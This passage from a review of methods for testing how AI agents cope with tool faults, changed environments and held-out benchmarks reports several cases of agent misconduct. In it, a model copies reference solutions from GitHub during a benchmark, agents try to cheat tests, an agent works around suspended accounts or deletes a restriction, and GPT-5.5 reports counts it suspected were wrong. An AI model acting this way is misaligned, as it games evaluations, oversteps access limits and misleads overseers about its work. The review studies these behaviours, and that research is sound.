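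Gupta tried to combine faults with other sources of unreliability. His reliability surface is a function *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs when the tester rewords the instructions with intensity *ε* and injects faults with intensity *λ*. With no rewording or faults, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has an *R* of 0.81 for two independent runs. The surface could show whether an agent that copes with rewording and with faults separately can also cope with both at once.

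The experiment was too small to show much about this. Gupta measured six points on the surface, using 20 tasks and two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta reports that 84.0% of tasks were solved in both of two runs when he also added faults. This figure is hard to reconcile with the design, since 40 pairs of runs can only produce multiples of 2.5%.

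Gupta also compared fault types and concluded that request limits did the most damage. The success rate was 93.8% with request limits and 98.8% with timeouts, a difference of four runs out of 80 for each type. A comparison of two agent designs also relied on few cases. A simple design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also has the model criticise its failed attempts recovered from 35 of 52. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, though the simple design may well be better at recovering from faults.

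### Faults modelled on real incidents

All of these testers chose their own mix of faults, and the mix largely determines the score. Iannillo and colleagues instead tried to base the mix on failures that people had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories for MCP tools and had a language model sort them by what failed and how long the failure lasted. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely with each other.

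Of the failures used to build the fault mix, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed answers, and 10% were delays or hangs. Permanent failures made up 91% of the total, and transient ones less than 1%. Rabanser and colleagues used almost the opposite mix, with faults that usually disappeared after a retry.

The truth for a typical agent is probably somewhere in between. People report recurring problems to a tool's developers but rarely report a timeout that went away. Iannillo and colleagues recognise this bias and describe their mix of faults as a stress test. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected were transient or intermittent, so their results provide almost no evidence about how agents handle such faults.

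The experiment used 25 tasks, three harnesses and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A language model scored the results from 0 to 10. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, but the agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on model and harness. In most cases the user would have received an answer, but a much worse one. A measure that counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of this drop in quality.

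Part of the fall may have been unavoidable, since a permanent fault can remove the only source of the data that a task needs. ToolMaze handles this by listing the remaining routes and counting a sensible stop as a success. Without such a list, a quality score can't distinguish an agent that gave up too early from one that did as well as possible.

Some agents did well by avoiding their tools. In one run, an agent converting units did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task, but 1.2 for using tools appropriately. In about 12% of the runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred, often because the agent made no tool calls. Without these runs, the fall in task completion is 67% instead of 60%. The unit conversions may have been correct, but an agent that gives an outdated exchange rate from memory hasn't adapted to a broken currency tool.

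The larger gpt-oss model retained about the same share of its fault-free score under faults as the smaller one, with an estimated difference of −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). This is a cleaner comparison than the one behind ToolMaze's 3.66, because both models belong to one family, but the interval is so wide that the larger model could be much better or worse. Together, the two studies neither support nor rule out the idea that larger size alone helps models cope with faults.

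### When a retry does harm

Retrying is the standard way to recover from a transient fault, but it isn't always safe. An agent may send a payment and lose the connection before the confirmation arrives. It may then pay twice if it retries, or never pay if it assumes the first attempt succeeded.

In the preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (November 2026), Xu measured how often software for running agents gets this wrong. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but adding an alert to a list is not, unless the receiving system recognises and ignores repeated requests.

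Xu took 96 stored responses from language models, each proposing an action such as updating a support ticket, and replayed them while injecting crashes, lost replies and other faults. The receiving system kept its own record of what happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simple versions of the software that carries out the actions each repeated an action 117 times. The full version repeated none. It logs each action before carrying it out and labels it so that the receiver can recognise a repeat.

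Preventing repeated actions did not guarantee recovery, however. Xu disabled the step in which the software, after a crash, checks the receiving system to see whether the action took effect. No actions were repeated, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action had taken effect, the software could not determine whether it had. The full version was also slower, handling about one-seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest version. When a fault stopped it from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 trials unresolved.

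The model responses were fixed in advance, so no model could replan, and the results concern only the harness. But they do expose a gap in the tests of agents. In ToolMaze, and in the pseudocode of Rabanser and colleagues, an injected error replaces the tool call, so the action never happens and a retry can't duplicate it. An agent that always retries immediately will do well on transient faults in both tests, but in a real system it could refund a customer twice. A tester could close this gap by carrying out the action, returning a timeout, and giving credit only to agents that check what happened before they retry.

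### From known faults to unanticipated ones

Fault-injection experiments can test how agents handle unanticipated obstacles even though testers choose every fault in advance, because a fault only has to be one the agent did not plan for. For example, an agent may not have planned for a currency converter that returns a negative price.

An agent may still know an injected fault from training. Recovering from a "too many requests" error shows that it can apply a familiar remedy, but not that it could diagnose a fault it has never seen. Developers can also train agents on published fault lists, which would make a high score even weaker evidence that an agent can adapt to unanticipated obstacles.

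A low score on known faults is good evidence of a weakness. ToolMaze's implicit faults are meant to be obvious, so an agent that accepts a confirmed booking with no booking number will probably accept subtler errors too. A high score is less informative, because the agent might still fail on a fault that nobody listed.

Testers can measure how well results carry over from one type of fault to another. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recovered from 90.2% to 90.6% of explicit transient faults in ToolMaze, but from only 30.0%, 29.0% and 55.0% of implicit transient faults, respectively. Testing only explicit faults would have made the three models look equally good. Across all nine models, the rankings on the two fault types have a rank correlation of about 0.72, but much of that could come from general capability. A stricter test would let developers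 tune their agents on some fault types, then score the agents on a type the developers had not seen.

Even a long list of faults would leave out some of what makes real obstacles difficult. In ToolMaze, the right response is always to retry, take another route or stop, whereas the agent with the read-only directory had to work out why the save failed before any of these would help. Zhu and colleagues note that their benchmark has no cascading failures, in which an unnoticed error in one tool causes trouble in several others. There is also nobody resisting the agent, because an injected fault stays the same whatever the agent does.

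The fault lists also mix technical failures with denials of permission. ToolMaze's permanent errors include tools that no longer exist, "Access Forbidden" and "Account Suspended", and an agent gets the same credit for working around any of them. This is harmless in a simulation where the agent has permission to use every route. In real use, working around a suspended account could be unsafe, yet it would still count as a success in the recovery rate.

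## Changed environments that break a working plan

Besides using general lists of tool faults, a tester can start from a plan that works, find an assumption it depends on, and make that assumption false. The idea comes from research on open-world AI, which studies agents whose surroundings change in ways their designers did not foresee.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, imagined an underwater vehicle, built for coastal water, entering a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and its sonar gives distorted readings. He argued that such an agent needs to compare what it observes with what it expected, work out which piece of its knowledge is wrong, and correct that piece without relearning everything. He also proposed plotting performance over time and marking each change in the environment. The resulting curve drops and recovers, much like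 the one Lang and Bliese modelled in people.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON on this problem from 2019 to 2023. Its solicitation, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), focused on novelty that violates assumptions in an agent's model of the world. By this definition, a change can be novel to one agent and irrelevant to another. Moving a file, for example, disrupts an agent that expects it in the old folder but not one that always searches for it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) instead defines novelty by how much the world differs from what the agent has experienced. This definition is hard to apply to a language model, because its experience includes more training text than any tester could read.

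*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAIL-ON tested its agents. Ten teams built agents, while six evaluation teams built changing environments, including versions of Monopoly and Minecraft, and hid the changes from the agent builders. One score divided an agent's performance after a change by an ordinary agent's performance before it. If the ordinary agent won 80% of its games before the change and the tested agent won 60% afterwards, the score was 0.75. Some agents did well without adapting, because their methods never relied on what had changed.

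### Finding an assumption and breaking it

To rule out this kind of success, Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that derives each change from successful runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carries out each stage. In one of the original tasks, an agent must start a server in the background, train a simple statistical model and register the model on the server. AGNI produces a changed version as follows.

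1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the records of these attempts and lists assumptions that they relied on but the instructions do not guarantee. In the example, the attempts used `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would make an assumption false. A change can affect what the agent observes, what it is able to do, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
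4. GPT-5.5 implements a change and writes a new solution that copes with it. In the example, it added a script, also called `nohup`, that the system finds before the real command and that refuses to start the server.
5. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment. The new one must pass and the original one must fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds, every success involved adapting to the change, and no attempt tried to cheat the tests.

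The instructions and the standard for success stay the same. Unlike in ToolMaze, the possible routes on a command line are too numerous to list, so AGNI shows only that at least one exists.

In one run on the server task, GPT-5.4-mini got the message "Operation not permitted", read the log, identified `nohup` as the problem and started the server without it. In another run, the same model kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got a working server. Judging the model from either run alone would have been misleading.

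Some changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent must count the errors, warnings and other notices in a set of log files. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini got zeros, treated them as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and found the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. GPT-5.5, usually the stronger model, also treated the zeros as suspect in one of its runs, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

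### How much seven models lost

Singh and colleagues use three success rates, each for a single attempt. *P*(base) is for the original task, *P*(novel) for the changed task, and *P*(disc) for the changed task when the instructions disclose the change without explaining how to deal with it. From these they calculate

adaptation gap = *P*(base) − *P*(novel)

disclosure gain = *P*(disc) − *P*(novel)

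recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

The recovery fraction measures how much of the lost performance comes back when the agent knows what changed, so it differs from the recovery rate in fault experiments.

Seven models each made five attempts at every task in a set of pairs of original and changed command-line tasks. The set has 140 pairs from the Endless Terminals collection (ET-eval), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). The table gives each adaptation gap in percentage points, followed in brackets by the success rates on the original and changed tasks. Some gaps differ by 0.1 points from the difference between the two rates shown because of rounding.

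| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
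| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

GPT-5.5 scores 97.0% on the original ET-eval tasks and 74.5% on the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. Telling the models about the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap across the seven models on this task set. If GPT-5.5 recovered that share, it would gain 0.717 × 22.5 = 16.1 points and score 90.6%, still 6.4 points below its original score.

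Singh and colleagues conclude that strong performance on the original tasks does not reliably predict adaptation, but the table supports this only in part. The rank correlation between original and changed scores is about 0.79 on ET-eval and 0.89 on TB-2. On TB-Lite it is 1, because the seven models finish in the same order both times. The original scores are therefore a good guide to which agent will do best after a change.

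The original scores are less informative about the size of the loss. The rank correlation between a high original score and a small loss is about 0.57 on ET-eval, 0.46 on TB-Lite and 0.29 on TB-2. With seven models, all three figures are very uncertain.

As in the psychologists' experiments, a model with a low original score can't show a large drop. Mistral-Large-3 lost fewer points on TB-2 than GPT-5.4-mini (14 versus 29) but a larger share of its successes (two-thirds versus about two-fifths). Dividing the score in the changed environment by the original score gives more consistent results across task sets. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept roughly 70% to 90% of their successes on every task set. GPT-5.4-mini kept 61% to 66%, and the other three models always kept less than half. This ratio seems to reflect something stable about each agent, although it mostly follows general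 capability. The main exception is GPT-5.4-mini, which kept less than its original scores would suggest.

Even that exception may partly come from how Singh and colleagues chose the tasks. To cover a range of difficulty, they grouped candidate pairs by how much the change hurt the performance of two models, Ministral-14B and GPT-5.4-mini itself, and sampled across the groups. If few candidates were especially hard for GPT-5.4-mini, this procedure would have over-represented those candidates.

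### Why agents fail after a change

Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the loss (range 59.2% to 82.1%), which suggests that most of the loss comes from not knowing what changed. The remaining loss suggests that the changed tasks are somewhat harder even for an informed agent, so the adaptation gap overstates how much agents lose by failing to adapt. However, disclosure also lets the agent plan around the change from the start, so it never has to abandon a plan halfway.

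To find out where uninformed agents go wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on the changed ET-eval tasks. An agent has recognised a change if it treats the evidence as unexpected, and has diagnosed it if it understands the cause well enough to respond. It has revised its plan only if the new approach gets past the obstacle.

| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
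|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was wrong equally often. GPT-5.5 then almost always found the cause, while Grok-4.20 failed to find it in nearly a third of the runs in which it had noticed a problem. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 15.2%, but half of its retries were immediately followed by another.

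All seven models succeeded more often when they diagnosed the change before getting past it. Mistral-Large-3 completed 57% of the tasks where it did so and 16% of those where it got past the change without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. This may be partly because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

The SAIL-ON results seem to conflict with this, since Holder and colleagues report that the ability to characterise a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt. But their agents had to classify the change under headings such as "objects" or "goals", which is different from finding out why a command failed. They also often had many games to adjust in, whereas a terminal agent has one run of at most 32 turns.

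The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 is also partly a comparison of settings, because Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 without reasoning. An agent that writes less about what it is doing also gives the judge less evidence that it has diagnosed anything. Extra reasoning isn't essential, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without it and did about as well as Kimi-2.6 on the changed ET-eval tasks.

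Singh and colleagues varied the reasoning effort for three models. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap narrowed only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort. More thinking can therefore help an agent adapt, but when models are compared at different effort levels, the differences between them may largely reflect the effort setting.

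### GPT-5.5 as task builder, judge and contestant

SAIL-ON kept the people who built agents apart from the people who built tests. In AGNI, GPT-5.5 built the tasks, filtered them and judged the runs, and it was also one of the seven models tested. This could have raised or lowered its score.

The filter favours GPT-5.5, because it keeps a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts. A task that GPT-5.5 can solve half the time almost always passes. One that it can solve a tenth of the time passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and one that it can never solve is always dropped. The filter does not require any other model to solve the task. This may help explain why GPT-5.5 lost only 9.1 points on TB-2.

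AGNI targets assumptions found in GPT-5.5's own runs, so a model that works differently might never touch what changed. Singh and colleagues found that this made little difference. Every model used the affected component in at least 90.7% of its runs on changed tasks, and at most 2.7% of any model's successes avoided it. Kimi-2.6 also beat GPT-5.5 by 0.2 points on the changed ET-eval tasks.

GPT-5.5 also rated how plausibly the changes could occur in practice, and gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence because the model had invented the changes itself. Human system administrators would be better judges.

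A more serious limitation for studying dangerous autonomy is that AGNI discards any change that led GPT-5.5 to try to cheat the tests. This gives a cleaner measure of adaptation but removes some of the obstacles most likely to tempt an agent into misconduct. With the remaining changes, the tests can still reward agents for removing restrictions. One task asks the agent to repair Python's package installer, and the change adds a system-wide setting that stops the installer from searching for packages. In one successful run, GPT-OSS-120B deleted the setting. That was reasonable given the task, but as with the read-only directory, the tests don't distinguish a misconfiguration from a deliberate restriction. Singh and colleagues suggest that future versions could include honeypots, forbidden resources left as bait, to see whether agents respect access limits.

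### Training for the measure

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training can improve adaptation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ECHO. GRPO rewards runs that do better than the model's other runs on the same task, and ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. One training set contained 8,000 ordinary tasks. The other two each contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 changed ones. The paired set had both versions of each task, while the unpaired set had different tasks in each half. The results below are for ET-eval, which shared no tasks with the training sets.

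| Training | Original | Changed | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, unpaired changes | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired changes | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Training on ordinary tasks widened the adaptation gap under both GRPO and ECHO. The results look less bad in the last column, which divides the changed score by the original one to give the share of successes that survived a change. GRPO left that share the same, and ECHO nearly doubled it. Training on changed tasks improved both measures, reducing the gap and more than doubling the share compared with GRPO on ordinary tasks.

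This is good news for developers who want adaptable agents, but it makes scores harder to interpret. The same pipeline produced both the training and test changes, so a trained model may have learned the kinds of changes AGNI tends to make. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0% with paired training.

Rewarding the model for steps that look like adaptation worked less well. Singh and colleagues first required the model to label the purpose of each command, such as "diagnose" or "revise". Together with paired training, this raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%. They then gave the model extra reward for attempting new fixes, labelled in this way, after a failure. The share of failures soon followed by a "diagnose" or "revise" label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%.

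### When a tool's interface changes

Developers rename a tool's fields, remove old functions and add new ones, usually without considering the agents that depend on the tool. Other recent tests focus on such changes and differ in how much information they give the agent about them.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests agents trained on recordings of successful runs. It renames the available actions, in one version to meaningless names, but does not change the task or its mechanics. The agent sees the new names, and using an old one produces an error. Since the agent has no hidden cause to discover, failure is mostly a sign that it memorised the old names.

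*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) combines renamed fields with outdated examples and irrelevant extra tools. A small repair layer raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 58.0% to 80.5% on one set of tasks and from 71.7% to 81.3% on another. An agent with such a layer would appear more adaptable even though its model had not been retrained.

Withdrawn tools cause a different problem. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) uses a program called ProEvolve to change an environment's data and tools. After tools were withdrawn, agents still tried to use them, received errors and failed to recover. GPT-5's number of tool calls rose to 20.6, a sign that it was retrying repeatedly. Wrong arguments accounted for less than 10% of failures, so agents that found the right tool could generally use it. About 20% to 25% of failures came from infeasible expectations, which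 the paper attributes to the benchmark and not to the agents. AGNI's requirement that a working solution exists is meant to prevent such failures.

The same requirement means that AGNI can't test whether an agent gives up when it should. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) mentions a benchmark, Bench2Robust, that also includes episodes in which no workable path remains. In such an episode, an agent that tries ever more drastic workarounds would worry a safety researcher more than one that stops and reports the problem.

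AGNI also leaves out the effect of experience, because its agents begin each task without any record of having done it before. *Experience Rot* (2026) studies agents that reuse records of their own successful tool calls. After a silent change to one detail of a service, such as a renamed field, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. Agents can copy an old call even when they have been given the new tool definition. LePine's students faced a similar problem when the rules of their task changed. An agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs could therefore have a small adaptation gap in AGNI and still fail often when a familiar service changes.

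## Held-out and automatically generated environments

The training experiment by Singh and colleagues illustrates how an agent may do well on any published test only because its developers trained it on that test or on something similar. Testers can respond by keeping some environments secret or by generating new ones, often with a program that searches for environments where the agent fails.

### Public scores and private scores

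A test is contaminated if its tasks or answers were in the model's training data. An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. One leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, a site that hosts such projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

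*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) was designed to keep some of its tasks secret. Besides 731 public tasks, it has 276 from the private code of 18 start-ups and 858 that the organisers hold in reserve. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the start-up tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Given the number of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's drop is about 3 to 13 percentage points, and the interval for Opus 4.1's drop just includes zero.

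Contamination would explain these drops, but the start-ups' code may be harder to work with, or the graders may be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail, and others check too little. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired set. If overly strict tests are more common among the private tasks, private scores will be lower even without contamination.

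A random split removes most of these differences. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks that require real online tools, and a randomly chosen half are public. The 20 models tested scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the other half. For a model that passes 65% of tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points in either direction.

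All but one of the models did at least as well on the public half. This could happen without contamination if the public half was easier, since every model faced the same split. An easier half doesn't so readily explain why the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate and not as evidence of contamination.

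Testers can collect new tasks instead of keeping existing ones secret. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,319 software problems reported since January 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run in the OpenHands harness, solved 19.25% of them. With the same settings, it solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, an older public set.

Unfamiliar projects explain only a small part of the drop from 43.20% to 19.25%. The agent solved 22.96% of new problems from projects that the older benchmark had also used, compared with 18.89% of the rest. It may have remembered solutions to the old problems, a form of contamination. The benchmarks were also built differently, since people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unclear and unfair tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues built their set automatically. *BenchChecker* (2026) suggests that contamination is the smaller factor. Removing the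 tasks it classed as contaminated lowered the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified by at most 11.8% of their value, compared with 55% for the drop here. However, the two studies tested different agents, and BenchChecker's method may miss some contamination.

Held-out cases sometimes show that an agent has overfitted its work to the cases it could see. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), agents write engineering simulation programs and check them against public cases as they work. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.21 on the public cases and 42.00 on the held-out ones. The lower score may reflect overfitting to the public cases, but the held-out cases also have different physical inputs and coverage.

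*OWE-Bench* (2026) controls for hidden cases being harder by measuring how much a fixed design's score falls on them, since a fixed design can't have overfitted during the test. On one concrete-building design task, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

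Scores don't always fall on newly generated cases. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), all three agents did at least as well on new cases as on public ones. OpenAI's Codex, for example, averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones. These scores are so close to the maximum that small differences could be missed, but they show no sign of contamination.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing public tasks with unreleased tasks of matched difficulty, but warns that a gap can remain even after formal matching. The gap is hard to interpret when the two sets clearly differ. The official *ARC-AGI-3* leaderboard excludes scores on the public games, partly because those games are easier than the private ones.

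These gaps don't measure how well agents adapt to obstacles, because a private programming task may contain no obstacles and an agent can fail it just because it is difficult. To measure adaptability, a tester would have to keep the obstacles secret as well as the tasks.

### Searching for environments that an agent fails

Generating environments automatically removes the need to keep a fixed test set secret, but most random environments are uninteresting. A maze generator that places walls at random rarely produces a real maze. If the generator is instead rewarded whenever the agent fails, it can wall off the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) solved this problem by adding a second agent and rewarding the generator for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't.

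Regret is the difference between the best result that anyone could have achieved in an environment and the result that the agent did achieve. The best possible result is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues use the second agent's result in its place:

regret(*θ*) = *U*(antagonist, *θ*) − *U*(protagonist, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the layout of the environment, the protagonist is the agent in training, the antagonist is the second agent, and *U* is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and loses 1% of its value with each step.

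| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room, both arrive in 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, in 20 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, in 100 steps | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

Impossible and trivial mazes both have zero regret. The highest regret comes from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder as it learns. The method, called PAIRED, repeats four steps:

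1. A third program, the adversary, places the start, the goal and the walls.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. PAIRED calculates the regret.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three, rewarding the adversary and the antagonist for high regret and the protagonist for low regret.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if this process reaches an equilibrium in which neither side can improve, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, but protagonists trained with PAIRED still solved a hand-made labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a generator that was trained only to make them fail solved the two mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

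An earlier system, POET, generated terrain for a simulated two-legged walker. It tried many new terrains and used hand-set reward thresholds to discard unsuitable ones. ACCEL, published in 2022, does not need a second agent. It starts with simple environments, makes small edits to them and keeps the versions with high estimated regret.

These methods were designed for training, and their regret estimates can mislead when used as test scores. To reduce noise, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Suppose both agents solve a maze half the time and each gets four attempts. The antagonist will solve it at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, while the protagonist will average 50%. The calculated regret will average about 0.44, even though the agents are equally good. A tester should therefore compare the two agents' average scores.

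### Stress tests for aircraft and cars

Engineers who test safety-critical systems also search for failures, but they want to know which failures are most likely. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method for finding them and applies it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. A simulator introduces a disturbance at each step, such as a pilot's turn or a sensor error. Reinforcement learning then looks for the sequence *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ that ends in failure and has the highest probability

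*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ)

For example, ten small sensor errors with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001. If they cause a collision, the search ranks them above a single strange manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001. A differential version of the method looks for failures in one system but not in another, which is similar to the idea behind regret.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues found that the method tended to produce crashes no car could have avoided and to repeat the same types of crash. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

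To apply this to language-model agents, a tester would need to know how often each obstacle occurs in practice. The failure reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected could be a starting point, though they are biased.

### Generated tests for language-model agents

Language models can now write whole environments cheaply. *AutoEnv* (2025) produced them for about $4.12 each and tested seven models in 36 of them. Some had descriptions that suggested the opposite of how things worked. For example, poison might restore health. Models scored higher in these environments than in ordinary ones, but when *AutoEnv* reversed the descriptions in existing environments and kept the rules the same, the tasks became harder. The environments generated with misleading descriptions were probably simpler in other ways, so averages over generated environments can be misleading.

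*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for agent failures and tests explanations for them. It starts from a benchmark task that an agent has failed, builds a variation and runs the agent on it. When the agent fails again, a language model proposes a cause, such as stopping after a calculation without saving the report. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the proposed cause but change the setting. If the original task was to analyse a spreadsheet, a sibling might ask for a database query whose result the agent must also save.

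Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness. They tested 119 of the proposed explanations on sibling tasks, and 94 of these got the intended minimum of three siblings. For 48 of the 94, the error didn't recur in any sibling, and for only 20 did it recur in at least two-thirds of them. A plausible explanation of one failed run is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do on other tasks, at least when a language model writes the explanation.

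Even the 20 confirmed explanations don't show that an agent usually makes the error. ProbeAgent gives an agent three attempts at each task and counts the error as recurring if it happens in any of them. An error that occurs in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of appearing at least once in three attempts and a 73% chance of meeting the two-thirds standard over three siblings.

Building valid tests was difficult too. In 1,451 rounds of construction, simple checks rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or because an agent that did nothing passed. A separate AI reviewer then rejected another 638. The most common problem, found in 565 rounds, was that an agent could get credit without doing the work.

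### Failures that search finds by chance

A search for failures also finds bad luck. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time in every one of 200 environments, and the tester runs it five times in each. The probability of at least four failures in a given environment is

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.031

About six of the 200 environments will therefore show a failure rate of 80% or more, even though all 200 are equally hard. A search through 2,000 environments would find about 62 such environments. The tester could easily invent a convincing explanation for each one's high failure rate.

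Running the selected environments again solves most of this problem. Suppose the agent fails 90% of the time in five of the 200 environments, which are its weak spots, and 30% of the time in the other 195. After the first five runs of each environment, the tester will select about 4.6 of the weak spots and 6 of the ordinary environments, so more than half of the selected environments will not be weak spots. If the tester then runs each selected environment ten more times and requires at least eight failures, about 4.3 weak spots will remain and almost certainly no ordinary environments.

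The tester should estimate the failure rate from the new runs alone, because the environment was selected for its failures in the first runs. If an ordinary environment failed in four of its first five runs and three of ten reruns, combining them would give a failure rate of 47%, which is still much too high.

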